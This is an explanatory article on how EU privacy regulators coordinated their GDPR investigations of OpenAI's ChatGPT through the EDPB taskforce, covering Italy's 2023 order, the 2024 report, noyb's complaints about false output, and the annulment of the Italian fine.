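# The EDPB ChatGPT Taskforce: how EU privacy authorities coordinated their investigations of OpenAI

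## How the taskforce was created and what it was asked to do, 2023 to January 2024

The ChatGPT taskforce is a working group of European privacy regulators. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings those regulators together, created it on 13 April 2023, two weeks after the Italian regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI is the American company that runs the chatbot ChatGPT, which it released to the public on 30 November 2022. Regulators in several countries were looking into OpenAI over ChatGPT, each under its own national powers, and the Board wanted them to share what they learned. The taskforce reported its interim views in May 2024. By then OpenAI had an establishment in Ireland, and the Irish regulator was taking over its supervision. In 2025 the Board extended the taskforce's work to generative AI in general, meaning systems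 that produce text, images and other content on request.

### Who enforces the GDPR, and why no authority led on OpenAI

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since 2018. It places duties on the controller, the company or body that decides why and how to process personal data. A controller needs a legal basis for this processing, such as consent, the performance of a contract, or legitimate interest. Legitimate interest does not require consent, but it applies only if people's rights do not outweigh the controller's interest.

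National supervisory authorities, not the EDPB, police companies. These authorities, such as the Garante in Italy, the AEPD in Spain, the CNIL in France and the Data Protection Commission (DPC) in Ireland, can investigate, give orders and fine. The GDPR's one-stop-shop rule is meant to spare a company from answering to all of them over the same conduct. If a controller has its main establishment in an EU country and its processing affects people in more than one EU country, the authority where it is established takes the lead and drafts the decision. The other authorities may object, and if they cannot agree, the EDPB settles the dispute with a decision that binds the lead authority.

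The Board used this procedure at the meeting that created the taskforce. According to the EDPB (2023), the Irish authority, the lead authority for Meta, had drafted a decision about Facebook's transfers of data to the United States, and several other authorities had objected. The Board ruled on whether the final decision had to include a fine or an order to bring the processing into compliance, and the Irish authority then had a month to adopt it.

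The one-stop-shop did not apply to OpenAI in 2023 because the company was based in California and had no establishment in the EU until 15 February 2024. The GDPR still applied, since it covers companies outside the EU that offer services to people inside it. The one-stop-shop is an exception to the general rule that each authority is competent on its own country's territory. Without an EU establishment, OpenAI fell under the general rule, so every authority could act without waiting for the others. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision in which the Italian authority later fined OpenAI, uses this reasoning. A court annulled the fine in March 2026, but the rule also has support in guidelines from 2016, which the EDPB endorsed in 2018. These required a company with no EU establishment to deal with the authority of each member state where it was active.

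On 20 March 2023, a bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's chats and exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of some paying subscribers. Three days later, OpenAI notified only the Irish authority. It told the Garante, the Italian authority, that it was about to set up an Irish subsidiary and had assumed in good faith that the Irish authority would inform the others. The Garante rejected this explanation because the subsidiary did not yet exist on the day of the leak, and an establishment has to be a real and lasting operation. In its view, OpenAI should have notified every authority whose residents were affected, including the Garante, because 440 of the affected users were in Italy.

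### Italy's emergency order

Press reports of that bug led the Garante to open an inquiry on its own initiative, and on 30 March 2023 it issued an emergency order. The order, which the press called a ban, was legally a temporary limitation on processing the data of people in Italy. It took effect immediately and was to last until the authority had finished investigating. The Garante's president adopted it alone, under a rule for urgent cases, and the authority's board ratified it on 8 April.

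The Garante (2023) gave four grounds for its order, and the data leak was not among them. It said that OpenAI gave no information to users or to the other people whose data it had collected, and that it had no appropriate legal basis for gathering personal data to train its models. It also said that the processing was inaccurate, because ChatGPT's output about people did not always match the facts, and that nothing checked users' ages, although OpenAI's terms reserved the service for people aged 13 and over. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) lists the GDPR provisions that the authority considered breached, which cover the basic principles of processing, lawfulness, children's consent, information to the people concerned, and data protection by design. OpenAI had 20 days to reply. It blocked access from Italy and offered to cooperate.

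Talks moved fast. The two sides met by video on 5 April, OpenAI sent letters on the 6th and 7th asking the authority to lift the order, and on 11 April the authority named its price. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) has nine conditions, and meeting the first seven by 30 April would suspend the limitation. OpenAI had to:

- publish a notice explaining how it used personal data for training, addressed to non-users as well as users, and put a link to it where people would see it before signing up;
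- give people in Italy online tools to object to the use of their data for training, and to have false information about themselves corrected or, if that was technically impossible, erased;
- stop relying on contract as the legal basis for training on users' data, and choose consent or legitimate interest instead;
- ask all users in Italy for their age.

Under the remaining two conditions, OpenAI had until 15 May to run an information campaign in the Italian media, with content agreed in advance with the Garante, and until 31 May to submit a plan for proper age verification.

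On 28 April OpenAI told the Garante that it had complied with the first seven points, and ChatGPT was available in Italy again the same day, according to *OpenAI* (2023), an Associated Press report in The Hill. But OpenAI had complied only loosely. The Garante had asked for an age gate that would keep minors out; OpenAI built one that turned away children under 13 but admitted those from 13 to 17 if they confirmed that a parent had agreed. OpenAI also had no finished tool for correcting false statements. It said it was still researching the matter, and in the meantime people could write to an email address or fill in the form for objections and erasure. Inaccuracy was the only one of the four grounds in the March order that a new notice or form could not fix, and it came up again at every later stage of the affair.

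The case stayed open after the service returned. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* notes that the authority still wanted the age verification and the campaign. OpenAI ran newspaper notices and an interview for the campaign without agreeing the content first, and the Garante objected strongly on 18 May. In its statement on the reopening, quoted by The Decoder (2023), the authority had said that its inquiry would go on "also under the umbrella" of a new European taskforce.

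### Spain's request and the plenary of 13 April 2023

The idea of taking ChatGPT to the EDPB came from Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD. *Spain initiates pre-investigative proceedings against OpenAI, owner of ChatGPT* (Cañedo and Rodriguez Castro, 2023) reports that the AEPD called on the Board at the beginning of April to make the chatbot a priority for joint European action. In a statement quoted by PYMNTS, the agency argued that ChatGPT was a worldwide processing operation that might significantly affect people's rights. A spokesperson said the agency wanted "harmonised actions" under the GDPR, according to a Reuters report relayed by IAPP, the privacy professionals' association.

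The minutes of the EDPB's *78th Plenary meeting* (2023) list the ChatGPT item last, under "any other business", as an update from the Italian authority, and do not mention Spain's request. Reuters reported that the item was added to the agenda after Spain asked for it, in *European privacy watchdog creates ChatGPT task force* (2023), published by Inquirer Business. The two accounts are broadly compatible, since Spain wanted the discussion and Italy was the only member with an order to report on.

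After the Italian update, the members discussed the need to exchange information so that enforcement would be consistent. They decided to launch a taskforce to exchange information and foster cooperation on "possible enforcement actions" concerning ChatGPT. They also agreed to prepare a separate mandate on generative AI for one of the Board's standing expert groups.

An anonymous source at one national authority gave Reuters a different account of the mood. The source said members hoped to align their positions and set general policies that "are transparent", but were not seeking to punish OpenAI or make rules that would affect it. This account calls for some caution, because the source also described those present as experts exchanging opinions rather than decision makers. Those present adopted a binding decision against Meta at the same meeting, and the minutes explicitly refer to enforcement.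 The source may have fairly described what some authorities hoped for, but not what all of them were doing, since Spain opened its own investigation the same day.

### The national investigations

The AEPD announced its case on 13 April 2023. In the post that King (2023) reproduces, the agency said it was starting preliminary investigative steps against OpenAI on its own initiative and would coordinate with its European counterparts through the group just created at the EDPB. It cited a possible breach of data protection law but, unlike the Garante, did not list specific failings.

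In France, the CNIL had received complaints, and on the same day, 13 April, it announced a procedure to examine five of them. *ChatGPT scrutinised by data protection agencies* (Blocman, 2023) reports that one came from Eric Bothorel, a member of parliament, who alleged possible breaches of the GDPR. The French government was reluctant to follow Italy, and its digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said that blocking ChatGPT was not the answer.

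Reuters reported that Germany's data protection commissioner had warned that the law would allow a measure like Italy's there. Poland's authority opened an investigation later in the year. Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges* connects the Polish investigation and a later Austrian case to the problem of people who cannot get false information about themselves corrected.

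Within a few months OpenAI faced one emergency order, two inquiries that authorities had opened on their own initiative, and others that began with complaints. At a hearing in Rome in April 2024, the company told the Garante that it had fewer than 400 employees at the start of 2023 and had had to answer requests from many authorities in a very short time. OpenAI was arguing for leniency and had every reason to say this, but it described quite accurately the burden that the one-stop-shop exists to prevent.

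### Coordination without powers

The taskforce was a weak substitute for the one-stop-shop. Joining was voluntary, and the EDPB's secretariat was to gather participants from the authorities "interested in joining". The group had no investigators of its own and could neither adopt a decision binding on its members nor fine a company. In its announcement, the Board referred to enforcement actions "conducted by data protection authorities", with the taskforce there to help them cooperate. In the Meta case, the Board could tell the Irish authority what its final decision had to contain, but the taskforce's mandate did not let it choose between the Garante and the CNIL if they reached opposite conclusions about ChatGPT.

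The taskforce's most concrete tool was a shared questionnaire about OpenAI's data processing. Its members drew up the questions together, and several authorities then put them to the company, each within its own investigation, as The Decoder reported. OpenAI would answer one set of questions, and the authorities could compare its replies.

The arrangement may have slowed the authorities down. Global Relay cites reports that various national authorities, which it does not name, were waiting for the taskforce to finish and make recommendations before they acted. However, when the EDPB (2024) presented the taskforce's report, it stressed that the findings did not prejudge the analysis each authority would make in its own investigation.

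That answer is legally correct, but the complaint is about how authorities behave. An authority that is free to act may still prefer to see what others do first, especially if it belongs to a group meant to find a common position. The Italian case shows at least that members did not have to wait. The Garante sent OpenAI its first questions on 4 April 2023, before the taskforce existed, and more on 6 October. It served the company with formal allegations on 26 January 2024, four months before the taskforce published anything. There is no record of comparable steps by Spain or France in those months, but this does not prove they were waiting for the taskforce, since such investigations are often slow and mostly confidential. Once OpenAI's Irish establishment took effect on 15 February 2024, the DPC took the lead on continuing matters, and an authority that had waited until then could no longer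 decide them alone.

### The vote of 16 January 2024

By January 2024 the members disagreed about how far the taskforce should reach. ChatGPT was no longer the only chatbot of its kind, and at the plenary of 16 January the Board had to choose between keeping the group to ChatGPT and extending it to other generative AI tools. The EDPB's *89th Plenary meeting* (2024) gives the result:

| Position | EU members | EEA members |
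|---|---|---|
| Keep the mandate to ChatGPT, as clarified | 17 | 1 |
| Extend it to other generative AI tools | 10 | 2 |
| Abstain | 1 | 0 |

The EEA members are the authorities of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which apply the GDPR without being in the EU. The 28 EU votes came from the 27 national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions. Every member therefore took a position or abstained. The minutes list the EEA preferences separately from the EU votes, while Business Post's *EU data regulators split on proposal to expand powers of ‘ChatGPT taskforce’* combined them and reported a split of 18 to 12. The vote concerned only which products the taskforce's members would discuss. The taskforce had no powers to expand, although the newspaper described the outcome as a refusal of new powers.

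The public minutes do not record which arguments each side made. They do show that the majority did not oppose work on generative AI in principle, because the members then decided unanimously that two of the Board's expert groups, on key provisions of the GDPR and on technology, should jointly prepare a request for a mandate on the subject. The Board had agreed in April 2023 to prepare such a mandate, and nine months later it was still preparing the request.

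What the majority did approve was a more exact description of the taskforce's job. The EDPB's *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024) lists three tasks:

1. to exchange information between authorities about their dealings with OpenAI and their ongoing enforcement concerning ChatGPT;
2. to help coordinate what authorities say publicly about that enforcement;
3. to identify "swiftly" a list of issues on which the various national cases need a common approach.

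The first task restates the decision of April 2023. The second is new, and is useful because one authority's press release can change how a company behaves across the whole EU. The third is the most substantive, but it covers only identifying the issues, and agreement on how to resolve them would still require each authority's consent. The Board also endorsed a public report on the taskforce's activities, which its members had already agreed to limit to ChatGPT.

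## The May 2024 report and the complaints about false statements

The taskforce dated its public report 23 May 2024, and the EDPB posted it the next day. *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB*, a summary by the Irish law firm William Fry, describes the report as the Board's first official document on how the GDPR applies to AI. The report covers the investigations from November 2022 to February 2024.

Several of those investigations were still open, so the taskforce could not yet give their full results. It instead offered "preliminary views", which it described as a "common denominator" among the national authorities, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. These views therefore include only what every authority could accept. If the taskforce's report doesn't address an issue, the members may have disagreed about it or not yet considered it. No authority had to follow these views in its own case.

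### Legal basis, stage by stage

The taskforce split ChatGPT's processing of personal data into five stages, which Global Relay lists:

1. collecting training data;
2. pre-processing the data;
3. training the model;
4. taking in users' prompts and producing output;
5. training ChatGPT on those prompts.

A company needs a legal basis for each stage of processing, and it may have one for some stages but not others. The stages also affect different people. Data from the web includes information about people who have never used ChatGPT, while prompts come from users, whom OpenAI can inform directly.

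OpenAI gathers training data partly by web scraping, the automated bulk copying of public web pages. Ashurst's *EDPB ChatGPT Taskforce Report* notes that OpenAI relies on legitimate interest for this. A controller that relies on legitimate interest must name the interest, show that the processing is necessary, and weigh the interest against people's rights. The weighing includes people's reasonable expectations, which is a problem for OpenAI because someone who posted on a forum in 2012 is unlikely to have expected to help train a chatbot.

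The taskforce did not give the result of this balancing test. It said that safeguards play a "special role" because they reduce the effect on people and can tip the balance in the company's favour. 5 Essex Chambers' *First GDPR compliance report by the European ‘ChatGPT Taskforce’* (2024), a barristers' bulletin, quotes its examples. A company could define precisely what it collects and exclude certain categories of data or sources, such as public social media profiles. It should also delete or anonymise scraped personal data before training. The company must prove that its measures work.

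*How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* describes current practices at OpenAI that partly match these examples. The company says it excludes sources that aggregate large amounts of personal data. It also says it trains its models to avoid answering requests for private or sensitive information, but this training affects the models' output and doesn't remove the data from the training set.

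Article 9 of the GDPR forbids processing data about matters such as health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies. The exception most relevant to scraping covers data that a person has "manifestly made public". The taskforce read this exception narrowly, so data does not qualify just because anyone can see it. As the law firm Philip Lee explains, the controller must establish that the person intended, explicitly and by a clear affirmative action, to make the data accessible to everyone.

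The taskforce conceded that checking this case by case across the web was hardly possible. The Decoder's *EU data watchdogs tell OpenAI there's more work to do on ChatGPT* reports that it turned instead to filters, which should screen out sensitive data both during and after collection. But filters only reduce the amount of sensitive data in the training set. Any that remains still needs an exception, and the taskforce did not explain which one would cover it.

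OpenAI also relies on legitimate interest for training on users' prompts and uploaded files, and it lets users opt out. The taskforce said that OpenAI should in any case inform users "clearly and demonstrably" that it may train on their content, and that how well it does so counts in the weighing of interests.

### Fairness and transparency

The GDPR's fairness principle forbids processing personal data in ways that are unjustifiably detrimental, unlawfully discriminatory, unexpected or misleading to the person concerned. The taskforce therefore concluded that a company may not pass its own legal risk on to users, for instance through terms that make them responsible for what they type. If the public can use a chatbot, someone will sooner or later enter personal data. If ChatGPT is then trained on that data and repeats it to others, OpenAI could not argue in its defense that its terms prohibited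 users from entering it. OpenAI had described measures to deal with this, but the taskforce had not yet examined them.

The passage can be read as allowing OpenAI to write such terms but not to rely on them as a defence before a regulator. This fits the wording better than William Fry's reading, that the passage essentially prohibits such terms, and a non-binding report cannot prohibit anything.

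The duty to inform people depends on where their data came from. Article 13 covers data that a company gets from the person, such as prompts, and the taskforce expected OpenAI to tell users that their prompts may be used for training. Article 14 covers data from elsewhere, including scraped data, and exempts companies from informing each person when that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The taskforce accepted that OpenAI might use this exemption if it met the conditions, one of which is to make the information public. The notice to non-users that the Garante had demanded in April 2023 roughly meets that condition.

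### Why a warning does not make output accurate

Under Article 5(1)(d), the accuracy principle, a controller must take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate personal data without delay. Whether data counts as inaccurate depends on the purpose of the processing, so a chatbot company could argue that a false sentence does not defeat the purpose of training a system to write plausible text.

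The taskforce accepted part of this. It distinguished the data that goes into ChatGPT from the text that comes out, and acknowledged that OpenAI processes data to train the model, not necessarily to provide accurate facts. But it also said that users are likely to take ChatGPT's outputs as factually accurate, including information about individuals, "regardless of their actual accuracy" (quoted in ITPro's *ChatGPT answers still can’t be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance*).

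OpenAI had responded by warning users that ChatGPT makes mistakes. The taskforce wanted explicit warnings that the system produces text from probabilities, that its reliability is limited, and that a well-formed sentence "may be biased or made up". It added that these warnings help to avoid misunderstanding but "are not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle".

Transparency and accuracy protect different people here. A warning makes the user who reads an answer less likely to believe it, but OpenAI owes accuracy to the person the answer is about, who may see neither the answer nor the warning. If ChatGPT generates a false statement for an employer that a job applicant has a criminal record, a notice at the bottom of the screen may make the employer more careful, but it doesn't correct the statement or give the applicant a way to get it corrected.

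The taskforce did not accept technical limits as an excuse, writing that "technical impossibility cannot be invoked to justify non-compliance". Taken literally, this means that a company whose model cannot be accurate about people must stop it from making statements about them. The taskforce did not draw that conclusion. It also did not say what would satisfy the accuracy principle, for example whether it would be enough to reach a low error rate, block certain names or refuse to discuss private individuals.

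### Correction and erasure

The GDPR gives people the right to see the data a company holds on them and to have it corrected or erased. The taskforce said OpenAI must make these rights easy to use and keep improving the ways people can use them. It noted that OpenAI suggests erasure when ChatGPT's technical complexity makes correction unfeasible. It did not say whether this is lawful, although correction and erasure are separate rights and someone whose birth date ChatGPT gets wrong may well want the right one to appear.

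In its current help page, *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, OpenAI offers to stop information from appearing in ChatGPT's responses, which is less than erasing it. Inaccuracy is one of the accepted reasons for a request. Applicants need no account, but they must prove their identity, link to the chats in question and explain what is wrong. OpenAI then weighs the request against freedom of expression and the public interest, and it may refuse. The company says it cannot independently investigate disputed facts. Its procedure treats inaccuracy as one factor among several, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to correct or erase false data without delay.

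### The questionnaire and the undecided question

The annex to the report reproduces the questionnaire that several authorities had sent to OpenAI. The questions cover the legal basis for processing, the information given to people, data security, retention periods and the handling of people's rights. William Fry suggests that other companies use the questionnaire as a checklist. The taskforce published the questions without OpenAI's answers.

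The main objection to the report is that it did not decide whether scraping the web for training data was lawful. Global Relay complained that key legal issues remained unresolved after a year, and doubted that the taskforce was close to giving the awaited advice. 5 Essex Chambers was more favourable. It saw a way for AI companies to comply with the GDPR, because the taskforce had encouraged safeguards instead of declaring that scraping had no legal basis.

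The taskforce had a reasonable excuse for not giving a view on scraping, because the national cases were still open. But a preliminary view would not have bound anyone, and the taskforce did give a firm view on accuracy. Because it gave none on scraping, OpenAI could keep relying on legitimate interest, and investigators could not learn from the report how much filtering is enough.

### Max Schrems's date of birth

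The accuracy finding was relevant to a complaint that the Austrian privacy organisation noyb had filed with Austria's supervisory authority, the DSB, on 29 April 2024, a few weeks before the report came out. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), ChatGPT had repeatedly given a wrong date of birth for an unnamed public figure. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the complainant.

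Schrems had asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date. OpenAI refused, saying it could not correct the data. It could block answers to prompts containing his name, but only by blocking all information about him. He had also asked for access to his data, but OpenAI disclosed nothing about what data it processed, where the data came from or who received it.

The complaint relies on the GDPR's Article 5 for accuracy, Article 15 for access and Article 16 for correction. noyb asked the DSB to investigate, to order OpenAI to answer the access request and bring its processing into line with the GDPR, and to impose a fine.

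Techdirt's *Can ChatGPT Violate Your Privacy Rights If It Doesn’t Store Your Data?* praises noyb's record but argues that this complaint goes too far. Its title raises a serious question, because ChatGPT need not have a stored entry with Schrems's birthday in it, so there may be no record to correct. But the GDPR covers any processing of personal data, and the taskforce counted the production of output as one of its five stages. A false statement about a named person is therefore still subject to the law, even though the missing record makes it difficult to correct.

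The DSB tried conciliation on 23 May 2024, the date on the taskforce's report, and said it would send the case to Ireland if this failed. *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, noyb's log of the proceedings, records that OpenAI replied to Schrems's access request in June, but noyb considered the reply incomplete. It also records that the DSB decided in September that the case was not for it alone to handle, and that the Irish authority, the DPC, passed the case to a complaint-handling unit on 20 January 2025. noyb still listed the case as pending in December 2025, and there is no public record of a decision since.

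The DPC has meanwhile closed a similar dispute about access without a ruling. In the Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025), a person in the Netherlands had asked OpenAI for a copy of all their personal data used in training. In October 2024 OpenAI sent a copy of the personal data it held and some information about training, but the complainant was not satisfied. OpenAI then explained that its training data has no index by person. It could search for an identifier such as an email address, and had found no trace of the complainant's, but such a search could miss other mentions of them. The DPC asked the complainant to say if this was not enough, received no answer, and treated the complaint as resolved and withdrawn. Whether a search for one email address satisfies the right of access is therefore still undecided, and noyb is unlikely to let its own complaint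 lapse by failing to reply.

### Arve Hjalmar Holmen

The second complaint concerns a far worse falsehood. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had tried to murder the third, and was serving 21 years in prison. But the answer gave his correct home town, Trondheim, and number of sons, and the age gap between the two sons was close to the real one. When Holmen complained, OpenAI sent him a standard reply.

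noyb (2025) took the case to Norway's authority, Datatilsynet, on 20 March 2025. The complaint alleges a breach of Article 5(1)(d) alone. It asks the authority to:

- order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune its model, which means training it further, so that it produces accurate results about Holmen;
- restrict the processing of his data during the investigation;
- fine the company, which could cost it up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover.

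A noyb lawyer quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre said OpenAI's "tiny disclaimer" about mistakes was clearly not enough. The taskforce had reached the same view ten months earlier.

ChatGPT no longer tells the false story about Holmen. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reports that noyb attributes this to web search, which ChatGPT gained after Holmen asked his question. The change weakens the request for urgent action but does not settle the case. Search gives ChatGPT better material when it answers but does not itself change what the model has learned, so a false answer could return when ChatGPT does not search. The original conversation also still existed when noyb filed its complaint.

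Holmen could in principle sue for defamation instead. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (2024) considers libel law a possible but poor remedy for false AI output, because it varies by country and focuses more on damages than on preventing further false statements. The paper considers the rights to erasure and correction more promising, but questions whether they are technically feasible. Schrems's complaint is the better test of feasibility, since OpenAI told him it could not correct the data, while Holmen's shows more clearly how much harm an error can do.

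noyb directed the complaint at OpenAI's American company and argued that the Irish office was a formality, hoping to keep the case in Norway. It did not succeed. The case page of noyb records the DPC as lead supervisory authority by 30 June 2025. In late November 2026, twenty months after filing, the page still listed the complaint as pending.

### Opinion 28/2024 and the Digital Omnibus

The Board went further than the taskforce on legitimate interest in Opinion 28/2024, which it adopted in December 2024 at the DPC's request. The opinion covers AI models in general and uses the same three-part test, but it gives authorities more to check, such as whether the developer could have reached its aim with less personal data. It also lists factors that affect people's expectations, including the source of the data and whether they knew it was online. If a company trained a model unlawfully, an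 authority may order remedies up to deleting the model. The opinion leaves authorities to decide the outcome case by case, and it does not deal with sensitive data.

The Board took up that omission in July 2026 in draft guidelines on scraping for generative AI. According to the law firm Reed Smith, incidentally collecting sensitive data is not automatically unlawful under the draft, provided the company has concrete safeguards before, during and after training. The law firm Slaughter and May reports that the draft names legitimate interest as the most likely legal basis for scraping.

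EU legislators may now write that basis into the GDPR. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package to amend several digital laws and lower companies' costs (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026. Under their version of a new Article 88 bis, a company could process personal data to develop and run an AI system on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). People would keep a right to object (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*).

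The new article's effect would depend on whether authorities must still weigh the company's interest against people's rights. noyb's *AI* (2026), written about a leaked draft in September, warns that the company's interest would automatically prevail. In that case the taskforce's safeguards would lose their main purpose. But the text agreed in October refers to Article 6(1)(f), which contains the weighing test. If the test remains, the new article would mostly confirm what the taskforce and the Board had already assumed, and companies would still have to justify their safeguards. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and the wording can change until the two sides agree. The article concerns only the legal basis for processing, so OpenAI would still have to answer both of noyb's complaints under the accuracy principle.

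## OpenAI's move to Ireland and the fate of the national cases

On 15 February 2024 a Dublin subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, took over ChatGPT's users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland. OpenAI told the Garante that from that day the subsidiary contracted with these users, provided the service, and acted either as controller of their data or as a processor handling it on someone else's behalf. The DPC formally recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's EU establishment that same day and became the lead supervisory authority.

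The Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026), the Rome court that later heard OpenAI's appeal against its Italian fine, dated OpenAI's move to Ireland from the DPC's letter of recognition rather than from the incorporation of the Irish subsidiary. OpenAI had incorporated the subsidiary on 24 March 2023, almost eleven months before the recognition and one day after reporting the ChatGPT leak to the DPC.

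### What makes an office a main establishment

Under Article 4(16) of the GDPR, a controller's main establishment is its central administration in the EU, unless another of its EU offices decides why and how to process personal data and has the power to carry those decisions out. This left unclear whether an American company's European headquarters qualifies if it only carries out what managers in California decide. In Opinion 04/2024, adopted in the same month as OpenAI's move, the EDPB said that a European headquarters counts only if it takes the decisions on data itself. According to the summary in *L'Europa val bene una birra* (2026), a set of Italian conference slides, if those decisions are taken outside the EU, the company has no main establishment and the one-stop-shop does not apply. The company must prove where it takes them.

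noyb's argument that the Dublin office was a formality is relevant here. If OpenAI's staff in San Francisco choose the training data while Dublin signs the contracts, then on the Board's reading Norway's authority could have kept Arve Hjalmar Holmen's complaint. OpenAI's answer was that the Irish company provides the service and is responsible for the data. That describes legal roles, and does not show who takes the decisions.

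The DPC accepted OpenAI's position and the Garante did not contest the recognition, so the Rome court had no dispute to settle on this point. The court called OpenAI Ireland a "single establishment", which may matter because Article 4(16) defines the main establishment of a controller with establishments in several member states. The GDPR also gives the lead to the authority of a single establishment, but it is less clear that a single establishment must take the decisions. If it need not, a company could get a lead authority by opening one establishment that decides nothing, which is hard to reconcile with Opinion 04/2024. Neither the court nor the Garante described the evidence that had convinced the DPC, so their decisions do not resolve noyb's objection.

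### Who may judge conduct from before the move?

All sides agreed that the DPC would lead on OpenAI's conduct from 15 February 2024. But the national investigations were about ChatGPT's launch and first months, when every authority was competent on its own territory. The sides disagreed on whether those authorities could still finish their cases.

The Board had addressed changes of establishment in Opinion 8/2019, which the French and Swedish authorities requested. If a company creates a main establishment in the EU while a case is pending, the authority handling the case must transfer it to the new lead authority, which continues it in cooperation with the others. Earlier steps remain valid, and the lead authority may use the evidence already gathered. A move after the final decision does not affect which authority is competent. The Board chose this cut-off partly to reduce the risk that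 two authorities, or none, would claim the lead.

The Board caused trouble by writing in its opinion that the questions before it "mainly" concerned infringements of a continuing or continuous nature, meaning breaches that last over time or consist of repeated acts. The taskforce used similar language in its May 2024 report. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) quotes a footnote in which the taskforce said that pending proceedings on such infringements "should be transferred" to the lead authority. That left open what should happen to breaches that were already over, and the Garante concluded that it could keep them.

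### Decision 755

The Garante had served its allegations on 26 January 2024, three weeks before the move. OpenAI replied in writing in March and at a hearing in April, and the authority adopted Decision 755 on 2 November.

OpenAI argued that the GDPR did not apply when it launched ChatGPT as a free research preview, and began to apply only once people in the EU discovered it and started using it as a service. The Garante replied that an offer depends on what the company does rather than on who finds it, and that OpenAI had offered Europeans a free, easy-to-use service from 30 November 2022. By March 2023, ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly users in Italy.

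The authority then found five breaches and treated three of them as linked when it set the fine:

| Breach | Fine |
|---|---|
| No proof of a chosen legal basis before launch, inadequate information about training, and no age checks | €9,000,000 |
| Failure to run the 2023 information campaign as ordered | €5,680,000 |
| Failure to report the March 2023 leak to the Garante | €320,000 |

OpenAI's first draft assessment of its legal basis was dated 24 February 2023, almost three months after ChatGPT's launch. Its privacy policy was available only in English and told non-users nothing about training. The company pointed to about 170 posts, papers and notices it had published about its work, but the Garante saw no reason why ordinary people would have looked for them.

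The fine totalled €15 million, about 1.58% of OpenAI's 2023 worldwide turnover, and more than a third of it was for a badly run publicity campaign. The Garante also ordered a new six-month campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and online. The Cross-Border Data Forum article questions whether the fine was proportionate, since Clearview AI, a company criticised for mass biometric surveillance, had been fined €20 million, but it describes the findings as hard to dispute. OpenAI could have closed the matter by paying half the fine within 60 days, but it went to court.

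The Garante, which imposed the only fine over ChatGPT's launch, found that OpenAI could not prove it had chosen a legal basis in time. It did not decide whether legitimate interest is a valid basis for training, a question the taskforce's report also left open. It referred that question to the Irish regulator as a continuing matter, together with the allegation that ChatGPT's output about people was inaccurate.

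To keep the rest of the case, the Garante had to show that each breach had ended before 15 February 2024. This was easy for the leak, because the 72-hour deadline for reporting it expired on 23 March 2023. The breaches concerning legal basis and information were harder to classify. The Garante said OpenAI had completed them on the day of the launch, but in assessing their gravity it treated them as lasting until its emergency order of 30 March 2023. This inconsistency does not defeat the Garante's argument, because both dates fall before the move, but it supports one of the court's objections, that such classifications are uncertain.

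### The annulment

OpenAI appealed on ten grounds. The appeal automatically suspended the order to run a campaign. On 21 March 2025 the court also suspended the fine, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount, which it did in May. On 18 March 2026 Judge Damiana Colla annulled the whole decision on the first ground, competence, without examining the other nine. The full reasoning became public on 28 May, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site.

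The court held that the Garante had opened its case lawfully but should have sent all of it to Dublin as soon as the DPC recognised OpenAI Ireland. The Board's word "mainly" reflects its focus on long breaches, during which a company is more likely to move, but it does not exclude finished ones. A company can also move while a case about a finished breach is still open. Whether the case must be transferred depends on whether the authority has adopted a final decision, and in February 2024 the Garante had not.

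The court also objected on practical grounds that, if competence depended on the type of breach, a judge would have to examine the merits to determine which authority could examine them. Two authorities could also end up with parts of the same case, as happened here.

The Garante had argued that the rules in force at the time of a breach should decide who may punish it. The court answered that the rules were the same and only the facts had changed, because OpenAI now had an establishment in the EU. It also found that none of the exceptions that let a national authority act despite the one-stop-shop applied. These exceptions cover purely local cases, urgent temporary measures and cases that the lead authority declines to handle.

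The court's reasoning is weaker where it cites two rulings of Italy's supreme court that tie the Garante's powers to a company or a stable organisation in Italy. If the Garante needed an OpenAI office in Italy, it could not have lawfully opened its case in January 2024 either, yet the court had just accepted that it did. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), a law firm's commentary, however, places the judgment in a consistent line of case law.

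### A possible gap in enforcement

In *Establish, Then Escape* (2026), the legal scholar Theodore Christakis and the lawyer Giulio Monga object that the court took competence away from the Garante without showing that the DPC had gained it. A lead authority's competence comes from the company's establishment on its territory, but OpenAI Ireland did not yet exist when the deadline for reporting the leak expired. If the DPC also lacks competence over the failure to report the leak on time, no authority can punish it.

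Christakis and Monga apply the same reasoning to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company with no EU establishment, which a dozen European authorities are investigating. If DeepSeek set up a subsidiary and had it recognised a month before the first fine, every pending case would fail. They suggest that the question may be one for the EU's Court of Justice.

A second article by PPC Land (2026) calls this a playbook for companies outside the EU. The playbook has limits: the establishment must be real, authorities can still take urgent temporary measures, and a final decision still stands if it was adopted before the move. The court also did not find that OpenAI had timed its move to escape a fine.

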